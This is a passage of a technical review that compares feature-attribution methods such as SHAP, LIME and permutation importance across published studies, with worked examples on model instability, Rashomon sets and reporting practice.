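Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, tested feature rankings for six models that predict whether a shipment of medical supplies travels by air or by surface. The data covered 5,964 shipments and 47 features. For each model, they replaced the five highest-ranked features with their averages and recorded how much the predicted probability of air freight changed.

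The five features SHAP ranked highest had an average effect of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 16.3 for LIME's top five and 4.7 for five random features. The smallest effect for any model was 14.0 points with SHAP's ranking and 9.2 with LIME's, while the largest with random features was 7.2. Both methods had therefore found features that the models use. SHAP's lead over LIME is less certain, since results varied more between models than between the two methods.

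Replacing a feature with its average produces impossible fractions in the 43 yes-or-no columns, so Balfaqih and Arief repeated the test with values drawn from other shipments. The effects were 19.3 points for SHAP, 17.9 for LIME and 5.9 for random features. Drawn values avoid the fractions but can still give one shipment two destination countries.

Random order was also a weak baseline. Thirty-eight of the columns represent destination countries, so five random features include about four countries on average. Each shipment goes to only one country, so most of those columns are zero. Ranking the features by how often they are nonzero might also have beaten random order.

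Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, covered far more ground, with 32 datasets and three kinds of model: logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. They compared KernelSHAP and LIME with feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and reports the change in output. One of their measures, the faithfulness estimate, correlates the scores with changes in the prediction. They grouped the results by how accurate the models were. For cases that all three models classified correctly, the group averages ran from 0.28 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and from −0.08 to 0.28 for LIME. (The published table reverses the signs so that lower is better.)

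Feature ablation scored between 0.81 and 0.94, but Pereira and colleagues note that the measure repeats almost the same calculation as feature ablation, so these high scores are no evidence that it explains models better than SHAP does.

The other faithfulness measure, selectivity, removes features in order of importance, much like a deletion curve. The methods scored almost the same on it, though LIME did slightly better than KernelSHAP in eight of the ten accuracy groups. SHAP had a large lead on the first measure, even though both measures were applied to the same explanations of the same models.

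### A fidelity score that was read backwards

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited explanations of models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar. They had 253 records with 83 features. After replacing the top k features with their averages, they calculated

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x without the top k)| / |f(x)|

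Ralinirina and colleagues found that fidelity for a boosted-tree model stayed at about 0.620 whether they removed 3 features or 82, and whether SHAP or LIME had ranked them. They attribute this to the model's overconfidence. If a model's outputs are always close to 0 or 1, they argue, the outputs shift by about the same amount whichever features are removed, so the score can't separate good explanations from bad ones.

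The formula allows a more favourable reading. Fidelity is 1 when the prediction does not change, so a low value means the removed features mattered. A value of 0.620 after three removals means the output had changed by 38%, and removing another 79 features did not change it further. That would happen if the model relied on a few features and both methods had found them. Removing three random features would help decide between the two readings, but the audit did not include this control.

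The paper treats high fidelity as good, which reverses its comparison of the two methods. It presents LIME's 0.984 for the neural network's top three features as a sign that they are important. By the formula, removing them changed the output by only 1.6%, whereas removing SHAP's top three changed it by 16.1%. SHAP's top three had the larger effect for all six models, though the difference was often very small. Its "Trust Score" combines fidelity with stability, so an explanation can score higher because its top features have little effect on the output.

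### Why studies disagree about SHAP and LIME

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (June 2026), LIME's feature rankings matched the models' responses more closely than SHAP's did on both datasets tested. The study trained 85 models on each dataset and kept those whose error was within 15% of the best. It shifted each feature by the same amount and compared the ranking of the resulting changes in output with the ranking of each method's scores. The average rank correlation was 0.711 for LIME and 0.626 for SHAP on California house prices, and 0.313 for LIME and 0.290 for SHAP on wine quality.

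A shift test suits LIME because LIME reports slopes. Slopes also did best in the removal tests that added noise. In the example model at x = (0, 1, 1, 1), SHAP would do badly on a shift test because it gives x1 a score of 0, although raising x1 has the largest effect. That score would match the result of a test that replaced features with their averages, because replacing x1 does not change the output.

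This difference fits Balfaqih and Arief's results. SHAP led when they replaced feature values with averages or random draws, and LIME led when they shifted the values.

Gajewski and colleagues show this more clearly because they changed only the measure. They ranked eight versions of KernelSHAP, LIME and their own VARSHAP on three datasets. On faithfulness correlation, KernelSHAP with replacement values sampled from the data had an average rank of 2.13, where 1 is best, and the LIME versions ranked between 6.38 and 7.50. On a variant of the measure labelled "black", which probably replaces removed features with one fixed low value, that KernelSHAP version worsened to 6.63 and the LIME versions improved to between 3.13 and 3.88. A KernelSHAP version that replaced removed features with zero also improved, from 5.63 to 3.75.

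A method's settings also affect its results. Pereira and colleagues gave LIME 200 samples and a kernel width of 0.1, the same width that shrank its coefficients nearly to zero in the example model. They suspect that a poor choice of neighbourhood caused LIME's unstable results. KernelSHAP also had only 200 samples, for datasets with 93 features on average, so both methods might have done better with other settings.

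Some of the disagreement between SHAP and LIME is probably noise. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* scored both methods on three kinds of synthetic data, using ten training runs for each. Both scored 0.79 on linear data. LIME scored higher on smoothly curved data (0.66 to 0.62), and SHAP scored higher on data with abrupt changes (0.86 to 0.79). The intervals for the two methods overlapped on all three kinds of data. Random attributions scored between 0.56 and 0.65, so neither method was clearly better than chance on the curved data.

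LIME and SHAP make different errors on simple logical rules. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) trained decision trees on rules such as XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. LIME correctly gave the two XOR inputs similar scores, but under another rule it assigned importance to an input that didn't matter. SHAP tended to score one XOR input higher than the other, and correlation made its scores less stable. No method matched the known importances on average.

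The choice between SHAP and LIME for a single prediction should therefore depend on the question. SHAP suits questions about why a prediction differs from the average, and LIME suits questions about how it would change when a feature changes. Balfaqih and Arief explain predictions for one shipment of test kits to Nigeria. In most of their models, SHAP gave the quantity ordered a positive score and LIME gave it a negative one. Both scores can be right if larger orders make air freight less likely and this order is smaller than average. Its size then favours air compared with a typical order, but increasing it would still favour surface transport.

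### Giving permutation importance a common target

Comparing permutation importance with SHAP or LIME requires converting local scores to global ones and making all the scores measure the same thing, either changes in output or changes in error. *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) handles the first conversion by treating both global scores as averages, over cases for SHAP and over shuffles for permutation importance. The two averages still measure different things. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) points out that permutation importance depends on the true outcomes, but the average absolute SHAP value doesn't use them.

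SAGE, which applies the Shapley rule to the model's error instead of its output, provides a common reference for comparing the methods. Suppose again that the true outcome equals the example model's output, and that SAGE uses marginal replacement and squared error. Revealing x1 lowers the error by 4, and revealing both x3 and x4 lowers it by 1, so the SAGE scores for x1 through x4 are 4, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The permutation scores are 8, 0, 2 and 2. Shuffling doubles the squared error because it swaps one random value for another instead of averaging over them. Halving the permutation scores gives 4, 0, 1 and 1. The only remaining difference is that SAGE splits the contribution of the product of x3 and x4 between the two inputs, while permutation importance counts it in full for each.

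SHAP and permutation importance measure different things, so a disagreement between them isn't evidence against either. In the earlier example of a model that returns a + b when the outcome is a, SHAP gives the noise b as much importance as a, while permutation importance gives it none. Both scores are correct. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) sensibly reports both kinds of score and explains what each one measures.

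Galiş, Onchiş and Real Jurado (2026), in *Ψ-Resilience*, tested permutation importance and SHAP in the same benchmark. They generated data with 30 features, ten of which affected the outcome, and trained boosted trees on it. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the sizes of the coefficients used to generate the data. The table shows the rank correlations for outcomes with three to six classes.

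| Classes | SHAP | Permutation importance | Partial dependence | Dropping the feature and retraining | F-score (no model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.811 | 0.806 | 0.737 |
| 4 | 0.767 | 0.692 | 0.677 | 0.669 | 0.746 |
| 5 | 0.811 | 0.803 | 0.792 | 0.514 | 0.821 |
| 6 | 0.808 | 0.811 | 0.810 | 0.572 | 0.806 |

SHAP and permutation importance performed almost equally well except with four classes. But with five or six classes, the F-score, a classical statistic that compares a feature's average across the classes, did as well as either, even though it never uses the trained model. The benchmark therefore measures how well a method recovers the process behind the data, which is what Galiş and colleagues wanted to know, but it can't show which method is more faithful to the boosted trees.

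*XAI-Arena* (2026) also covers both methods, but it asked language models to rate the explanations. They rated SHAP highest for faithfulness, just ahead of permutation importance and far ahead of LIME. These ratings measure how convincing the explanations seem to a language model, and by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard they are not evidence of faithfulness.

### SHAP on the internal features of a language model

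In October 2026, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* used SHAP to explain probes, small classifiers trained on the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The probes predicted whether a film review was positive. Their inputs came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any one time.

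To test the SHAP scores, researchers increased the activity of each of 116 features in turn and recorded how GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. The rank correlation between the sizes of the scores and the sizes of these changes was 0.256 for a linear probe and 0.279 for a small neural network. For direction, the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, and neither was statistically significant.

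The failure on direction probably comes from the researchers' use of a plain average of each feature's SHAP values over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe, positive and negative values almost cancel in such an average, as they did for x1 in the example model, and the sign of what is left is random. The probe's weights, which keep their signs, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the changes.

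Scores for single sentences avoid this problem but did only a little better. With active features switched off one at a time, the average correlations for the linear probe were 0.202 for size and 0.144 for direction, and those for the neural-network probe were 0.077 and 0.094.

SHAP explained the probes, but the test measured GPT-2's choice of words, and a probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 hardly uses. The low figures are therefore not evidence that SHAP misreported the probes. For the linear probe, the SHAP values were exact, so errors in them can't explain the mismatch. However, the result does show that a probe's attributions aren't a reliable guide to the language model.

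The study also gives a reason not to treat agreement between methods as confirmation that they are accurate. SHAP and two slope-based methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other on the neural-network probe, much higher than their correlations with the measured effects on GPT-2.

### What each method is good for

The table combines these comparisons with each method's behaviour on the example model. It includes PDP because several of the studies use it instead of ALE.

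| Method | Question it answers | Where it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | What did each feature contribute to the gap between this prediction and the average one? | Removal tests with average or random replacement values; features the model ignores | Local directions; models that behave strangely off the data; showing how it split an interaction |
| LIME | How does the output respond, on average, as a feature changes around this case? | Tests that shift features; smooth models with a suitable neighbourhood | Sizes of effects at default settings; very narrow kernels; models that jump |
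| ALE | How does a feature's average effect build up over its range, close to real cases? | Correlated features | Interactions that cancel out; single predictions |
| PDP | What would the average output be if every case had this value? | Independent features, where its curves are the best additive summary | Correlated features, especially with smooth models; interactions that cancel out |
| Permutation importance | How much does the model's accuracy depend on this feature? | Held-out data with weak correlations | Strong correlations; single predictions; features that move the output but not the average error |

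### Using an interpretable model instead

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on any of these methods. Rudin would replace the black box with a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a sum of one-feature curves, so that the model is its own explanation.

One objection to explaining black-box models is that no explanation can be completely faithful, because one that was would be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. This objection is strong against explanations that imitate the model, like LIME's surrogate, but weaker against SHAP and permutation importance, which don't try to reproduce it. An exact SHAP value is a correct answer to a narrow question,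 but people may mistake it for an answer to a broader one.

Rudin also warns that a model built to imitate another can match its outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that used only those two could produce the same pattern. Similarly, the curve of 1.8·x2 predicts the example model's output fairly well from x2, which the model ignores.

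Rudin argues that black boxes are not generally more accurate than interpretable models on tables of meaningful features. She notes that three rules based on age and past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her co-authors repeat that interpretable models are not generally less accurate.

Selbæk and Hammer measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, on eight classification datasets. The black boxes averaged 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes and 0.895 for the predictor rebuilt from SHAP curves. They conclude that the evidence leans against Rudin, because a black box with SHAP keeps its extra accuracy and its explanation is almost as informative as the additive model would be.

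I think these figures support Rudin more than Selbæk and Hammer allow. The additive model was slightly more accurate than the SHAP reconstruction, and its curves show exactly how it makes predictions. The black boxes' advantage of 0.017 probably comes from interactions, as Selbæk and Hammer say, which one-feature curves leave out. Someone who chose the black box for its accuracy and explained it with such curves would miss what made it more accurate. SHAP scores for single cases include the effects of interactions but don't show which features interacted.

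Simpler models still lose some accuracy, and the loss varies between problems. In Balfaqih and Arief's freight data, logistic regression classified 84.3% of shipments correctly and a random forest 86.8%, a difference of about 25 shipments in every thousand. Comparisons on fixed datasets may also overstate the loss. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and improve the predictions by more than the choice of algorithm did.

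Regulators, customers and outside auditors often have to explain a model they didn't choose. A lender building a new model has a choice, and should first fit an additive model to the same data. If the black box is only slightly more accurate, the lender can use the additive model and won't have to defend an attribution. If the black box is much more accurate, the lender should find out which interactions account for the difference, since one-feature curves will not show them.

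## Repeating the analysis on retrained models and reporting it

An analyst who repeats an attribution rarely gets exactly the same scores, and to tell why, she has to vary one thing at a time. If she reruns the same method on the same model, any change is estimation error, which more sampling will shrink. If she switches methods, the scores may change because the new method measures something different. If she retrains the model, they may change because the new model uses its inputs differently.

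Caraker and colleagues repeated the analysis on neural networks trained on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, which form 435 pairs. They counted a pair as unstable if more than 10% of the runs ranked its two features in the less common order. Twenty runs of KernelSHAP on one network, each with a different sample of 50 background rows, left 11% of the pairs unstable, and using 200 rows reduced this to 4%. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable, so most of the variation came from differences between the networks. These were global rankings, and explanations of single predictions usually vary more between runs.

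The cases used to compute the scores should also stay fixed. With boosted trees on the same data, 37% of the pairs were unstable when each model had its own test cases, compared with 23% when all the models shared one set. Retraining needs a source of randomness. Without random sampling of rows or columns, XGBoost returned the same model for every seed, so an analyst using those settings has to vary the training rows.

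### Disagreement between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 22 of whom almost always used several methods on the same prediction. Twenty-one had often seen the methods disagree, meaning that they gave different top features, a different order or opposite signs. All but one thought the sizes of the scores were not comparable across methods.

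Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two explanations of a loan decision rank the inputs in the same order: income, debt, age and savings. The signs are all positive, except that the first explanation gives debt a negative sign.

| Measure | What it calculates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top features that appear in both lists | 1 |
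| Rank agreement | Share that appear in the same position | 0.5 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear with the same sign | 0.75 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0.25 |
| Rank correlation | Correlation between the two orders of a chosen set of features | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs in the same order | 0.83 |

They applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods based on a model's gradients. For a neural network trained on seven features from the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple predictions. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, which has 20 features, and stronger still for text, where rank agreement was below 0.1 in most comparisons. For images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when the features were whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

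Estimation error explains little of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores settled. On the COMPAS data, KernelSHAP evaluated all 128 feature sets. The pattern of agreement suggests that the methods measure different quantities. The plain slope agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over noisy copies of the input. Slope times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, and both report contributions. But methods that report slopes disagreed strongly with those that report contributions.

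In the example model, at x = (−1, −1, 1, 1), x1 has a slope of 2 and a marginal SHAP value of −2. Both scores are correct, but their sign agreement on the top feature would be 0.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and slope times input 7.0%. Their main reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%), and a match with intuition (32%), which is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

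According to the paper's summary, 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no way of resolving disagreements. This figure represents 12 of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements at work. Seven of the 12 had personal rules of thumb, and five had no clear approach. The other two participants used a measure such as fidelity.

Sarpong and Commey consider the question of which of two methods is correct usually ill-posed, because each rests on different assumptions. An analyst can first write down what each score measures. If the methods measure different things, she should use the one that matches her question. If they estimate the same quantity, as KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling do, a large difference means at least one estimate is poor.

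### Two equally good models with opposite rankings

Suppose the true outcome in the example is y = x1 + x2 + x3·x4. Because x1 and x2 are near-duplicates, the example model, 2·x1 + x3·x4, predicts it with a mean squared error of 0.2, compared with an outcome variance of 4.8. Another training run could produce 2·x2 + x3·x4, which has exactly the same mean squared error. At x = (1, 1, 1, 1), both models return 3.

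| Marginal SHAP values | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Twin | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average of the two | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The example model's ranking puts x1 first and x2 last, while the twin's does the reverse. In a deletion test with mean replacement, each ranking has an area of 0.625 on its own model and 2.125 on the other, compared with an average of 1.29 for random order. Each ranking is therefore faithful to its own model but worse than random order on the other. More sampling would not make the rankings agree, because the scores are already exact.

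Two models' scores can differ even when the models respond to their inputs in the same way. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, SHAP gave two equally good models different top features in 10% of comparisons on house prices and 12% on wine quality. Shifting those features revealed no matching difference in how the models responded in 76% of these house-price cases and 66% of the wine-quality cases. Some of these mismatches may come from the test, since shifting a feature measures the slope of a model's response, which SHAP does not measure. An analyst who finds a difference in scores should still change the features involved and rerun both models before concluding that the models differ.

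### Model class reliance

A feature's score in a single model can't show whether another good model would rely on the same feature. Fisher and colleagues therefore consider the Rashomon set, which is every model in a chosen class whose expected error is at most a fixed amount above that of a reference model. They define model reliance as a model's error with the feature scrambled divided by its error with the feature intact. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the set.

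In the example, adding noise with variance 1 to the outcome makes the best possible error 1. Among models of the form a·x1 + b·x2 + c·x3·x4 with errors up to 20% higher, reliance on x1 ranges from 1.0 to about 7.3, and reliance on x3 from about 1.9 to 3.4. A model in this set can ignore x1 by using x2 instead, but it has to use x3. The example model is at the top of the range for x1 and its twin is at the bottom.

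A low upper limit means analysts can drop the feature with little loss of accuracy, whichever good model they choose. A high lower limit means every good model in the class relies on the feature. When correlation makes the range wide, Fisher and colleagues suggest also computing the range with conditional permutation, which usually brings it closer to 1.

In their COMPAS study, the set allowed errors up to about 10% above the reference model's. Reliance on race and sex ranged from 1.00 to 1.56, and reliance on age, prior offences and a felony charge ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. Because the ranges do not overlap, they concluded that race and sex were probably not the dominant factors. The reference model's reliance on race and sex was 1.09, so examining that model alone would not show that another good model's error could rise by up to 56% when race and sex are scrambled.

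The range depends on the chosen class and tolerance. The 3.61, for instance, was the highest value any model in the class could reach, regardless of accuracy, so COMPAS itself might rely on those features more. Computing the range for neural networks was an open problem when Fisher and colleagues wrote. Retraining is easier, but a few dozen runs can miss the ends of the range.

### Why no ranking suits every model

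In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score.
- **Stable:** it is the same for every model.
- **Complete:** it decides the order of every pair.

The example model and its twin show why. A complete ranking must put one of x1 and x2 above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. The example model scores x1 higher and the twin scores x2 higher, so either order is unfaithful to one of them. The general proof applies the same steps to any two models that score a pair of features in opposite orders.

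The argument depends mainly on the assumption that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues show that this assumption holds when the two features are interchangeable in the data and the training procedure favours neither. Swapping the features in one model gives another that is just as accurate, with the two importance scores exchanged. Training is equally likely to produce either order, so two retrained models rank the pair in opposite orders half of the time.

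For retraining to change the order of two features often, they must be correlated and also have similar effects. In the breast cancer data, the worst perimeter and worst area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order was almost random, with a flip rate of 48%. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their flip rate was only 2%. Loan data from Lending Club had no unstable pairs. Age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86 in that data, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much. It is less clear how similar the effects must be. For features with a correlation of 0.9 and coefficients that differ by 0.2, the paper reports a flip rate of 48% in one experiment and 0% in another.

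Gradient boosting can turn a small chance difference in training into a large difference in importance scores. It builds trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* that if an early tree splits on one of two correlated features, the remaining errors slightly favour that feature in later trees. In their simulation with five equally important correlated features, credit became more concentrated as a single model grew, so training a larger model is a poor remedy. Averaging independent models with the same total number of trees avoided this increase.

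### How common unstable rankings are

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets and compared their global SHAP rankings. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models (at least three of the 20) ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable, including 35% of those with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the rest.

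This criterion is easy to meet, since one unstable pair among thousands is enough, even if both features hardly matter. Larger datasets have more pairs, which explains at least part of their higher rate. According to the paper's introduction, the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey did not measure that.

Caraker and colleagues consider 68% a lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But chance can also make a stable pair look unstable. If 5% of all possible retrained models reversed a pair, at least three of 20 would do so about 8% of the time, and many datasets have hundreds of pairs. The survey is good evidence that some rankings change in most such datasets, but weaker evidence about how many important rankings change.

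### Averaging over about 25 models

Their remedy is to train about 25 models independently, compute SHAP values for each and average them. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, this reduced the flip rate for correlated features from 18.7% to 3.7%. Computing SHAP repeatedly on resampled data for one model left the rate at 18.8%, because resampling addresses estimation error, not differences between models.

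The number of models needed depends on the pair. Let Δ be the difference between two features' average scores across models, and σ the standard deviation of that difference from one model to the next. To keep the chance of getting the order wrong below about 5%, the analyst needs

M ≥ 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models. If Δ is a third of σ, this gives 25. For worst perimeter and worst area it gives about 120, and averaging 25 models still left a flip rate of 29.8%. The paper reports no flips with 50 models, but it had trained only 50, so those averages may all have used the same models. If Δ is zero, no number of models is enough, and the right result is a tie.

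Caraker and colleagues calculate Z = |Δ|/(σ/√M) from the trained models and report a pair as tied if Z is below 1.96. A higher value establishes only the order of the averages. With 25 models and Z = 1.96, about 35% of the individual models would still rank the pair the other way, if the differences are normally distributed.

Their full procedure, DASH, also varies the training settings and selects models that use different features. Changing only the random seed worked about as well in simulations with a correlation of 0.9. Both methods scored about 0.98 for stability, where 1 means identical rankings, compared with 0.96 for the single best model and 0.94 for one very large model. On the breast cancer data, Caraker and colleagues report 0.925 for DASH, about 0.86 for changing the seed and 0.376 for the single best model.

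### An average describes a set of models

The averaged scores of 1 for both x1 and x2 match the inputs' roles in the true outcome but not in either trained model. Setting x1 to its average lowers the example model's output by 2 and leaves the twin's unchanged. Someone auditing a deployed model therefore needs that model's own scores, though someone studying the data may prefer the averages.

The difference matters for refused borrowers. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, the top reason for refusal depended on which of 25 models the lender used for 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants. Averaging gave every applicant a stable top reason. For a model that uses both income and debt-to-income ratio, they suggest citing the two together. But if the lender had deployed the example model, a notice based on the averages would list x2, which that model never used. Regulation B requires the notice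 to list factors that the system actually scored.

They also describe a SHAP audit of correlated features as a coin flip. This is true of which feature the next trained model will favour, but not of the deployed model, since an exact marginal SHAP calculation for the example model gives x2 a score of 0 every time.

A lender that wants stable reasons could deploy the average of the models instead. Because SHAP satisfies the additivity axiom, averaging the models' signed marginal SHAP values gives the exact SHAP values of the averaged model, provided all are computed with the same background data. In the example, the averaged model is x1 + x2 + x3·x4, which uses both features and predicts the outcome perfectly. The lender would have to run every model for each prediction.

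Another option is to report a group total. The combined score of x1 and x2 is 2 in both models, although the split between them differs.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions that divide a single prediction among its features. They argue mainly that every such method makes assumptions, and that a score has meaning only relative to them. They identify five choices, three of which matter most for SHAP and LIME: what it means for a feature to be absent, what the method compares the case with, and which altered inputs it uses. The other two matter for methods designed for neural networks. Integrated Gradients needs a path from the reference input to the case, and DeepLIFT needs a rule for passing credit back through the network.

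The table lists how this principle applies to the methods covered here and adds items on testing and retraining. It uses the example model, and the results for the retrained models are invented.

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The kind of dependence, the output scale, and whether the scores are local or global | Why does the deployed model return 3 for this case when its average output is 0? |
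| Method and settings | Software version, number of samples and any settings that affect the scores, such as LIME's kernel width | KernelSHAP with all 16 feature sets |
| Replacement values | How the method fills in absent features | Marginal replacement |
| Background data | The population, the number of rows and how the analyst chose them | 1,000 random training rows |
| Controls | Results for a random ranking, shuffled scores, a known model and a second replacement value | Deletion area of 0.625, against 1.29 for random order, plus the other three results |
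| Intervals | Variation between runs on the same model | x1 scores 2.00 ± 0.12 |
| Retraining | The number of models, what varied, their accuracy and how often the order changed | 25 models with errors within 5% of each other; x2 ranked above x1 in 12 |
| Ties | Pairs whose order the evidence does not settle, and whether this applies to one model or many | x3 and x4 tie in the deployed model; x1 and x2 tie only across the retrained models |

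The interval and the retraining result need separate lines because a narrow interval for one model doesn't show whether a retrained model would give a similar result. Caraker and colleagues suggest telling readers to treat unstable correlated features as "interchangeable contributors", but readers could take this to mean that the deployed model uses them all. A clearer note for the example would be: "The deployed model uses x1 and ignores x2. Other models of similar accuracy use x2 instead, so this ranking does not show that x1 matters more to the outcome."
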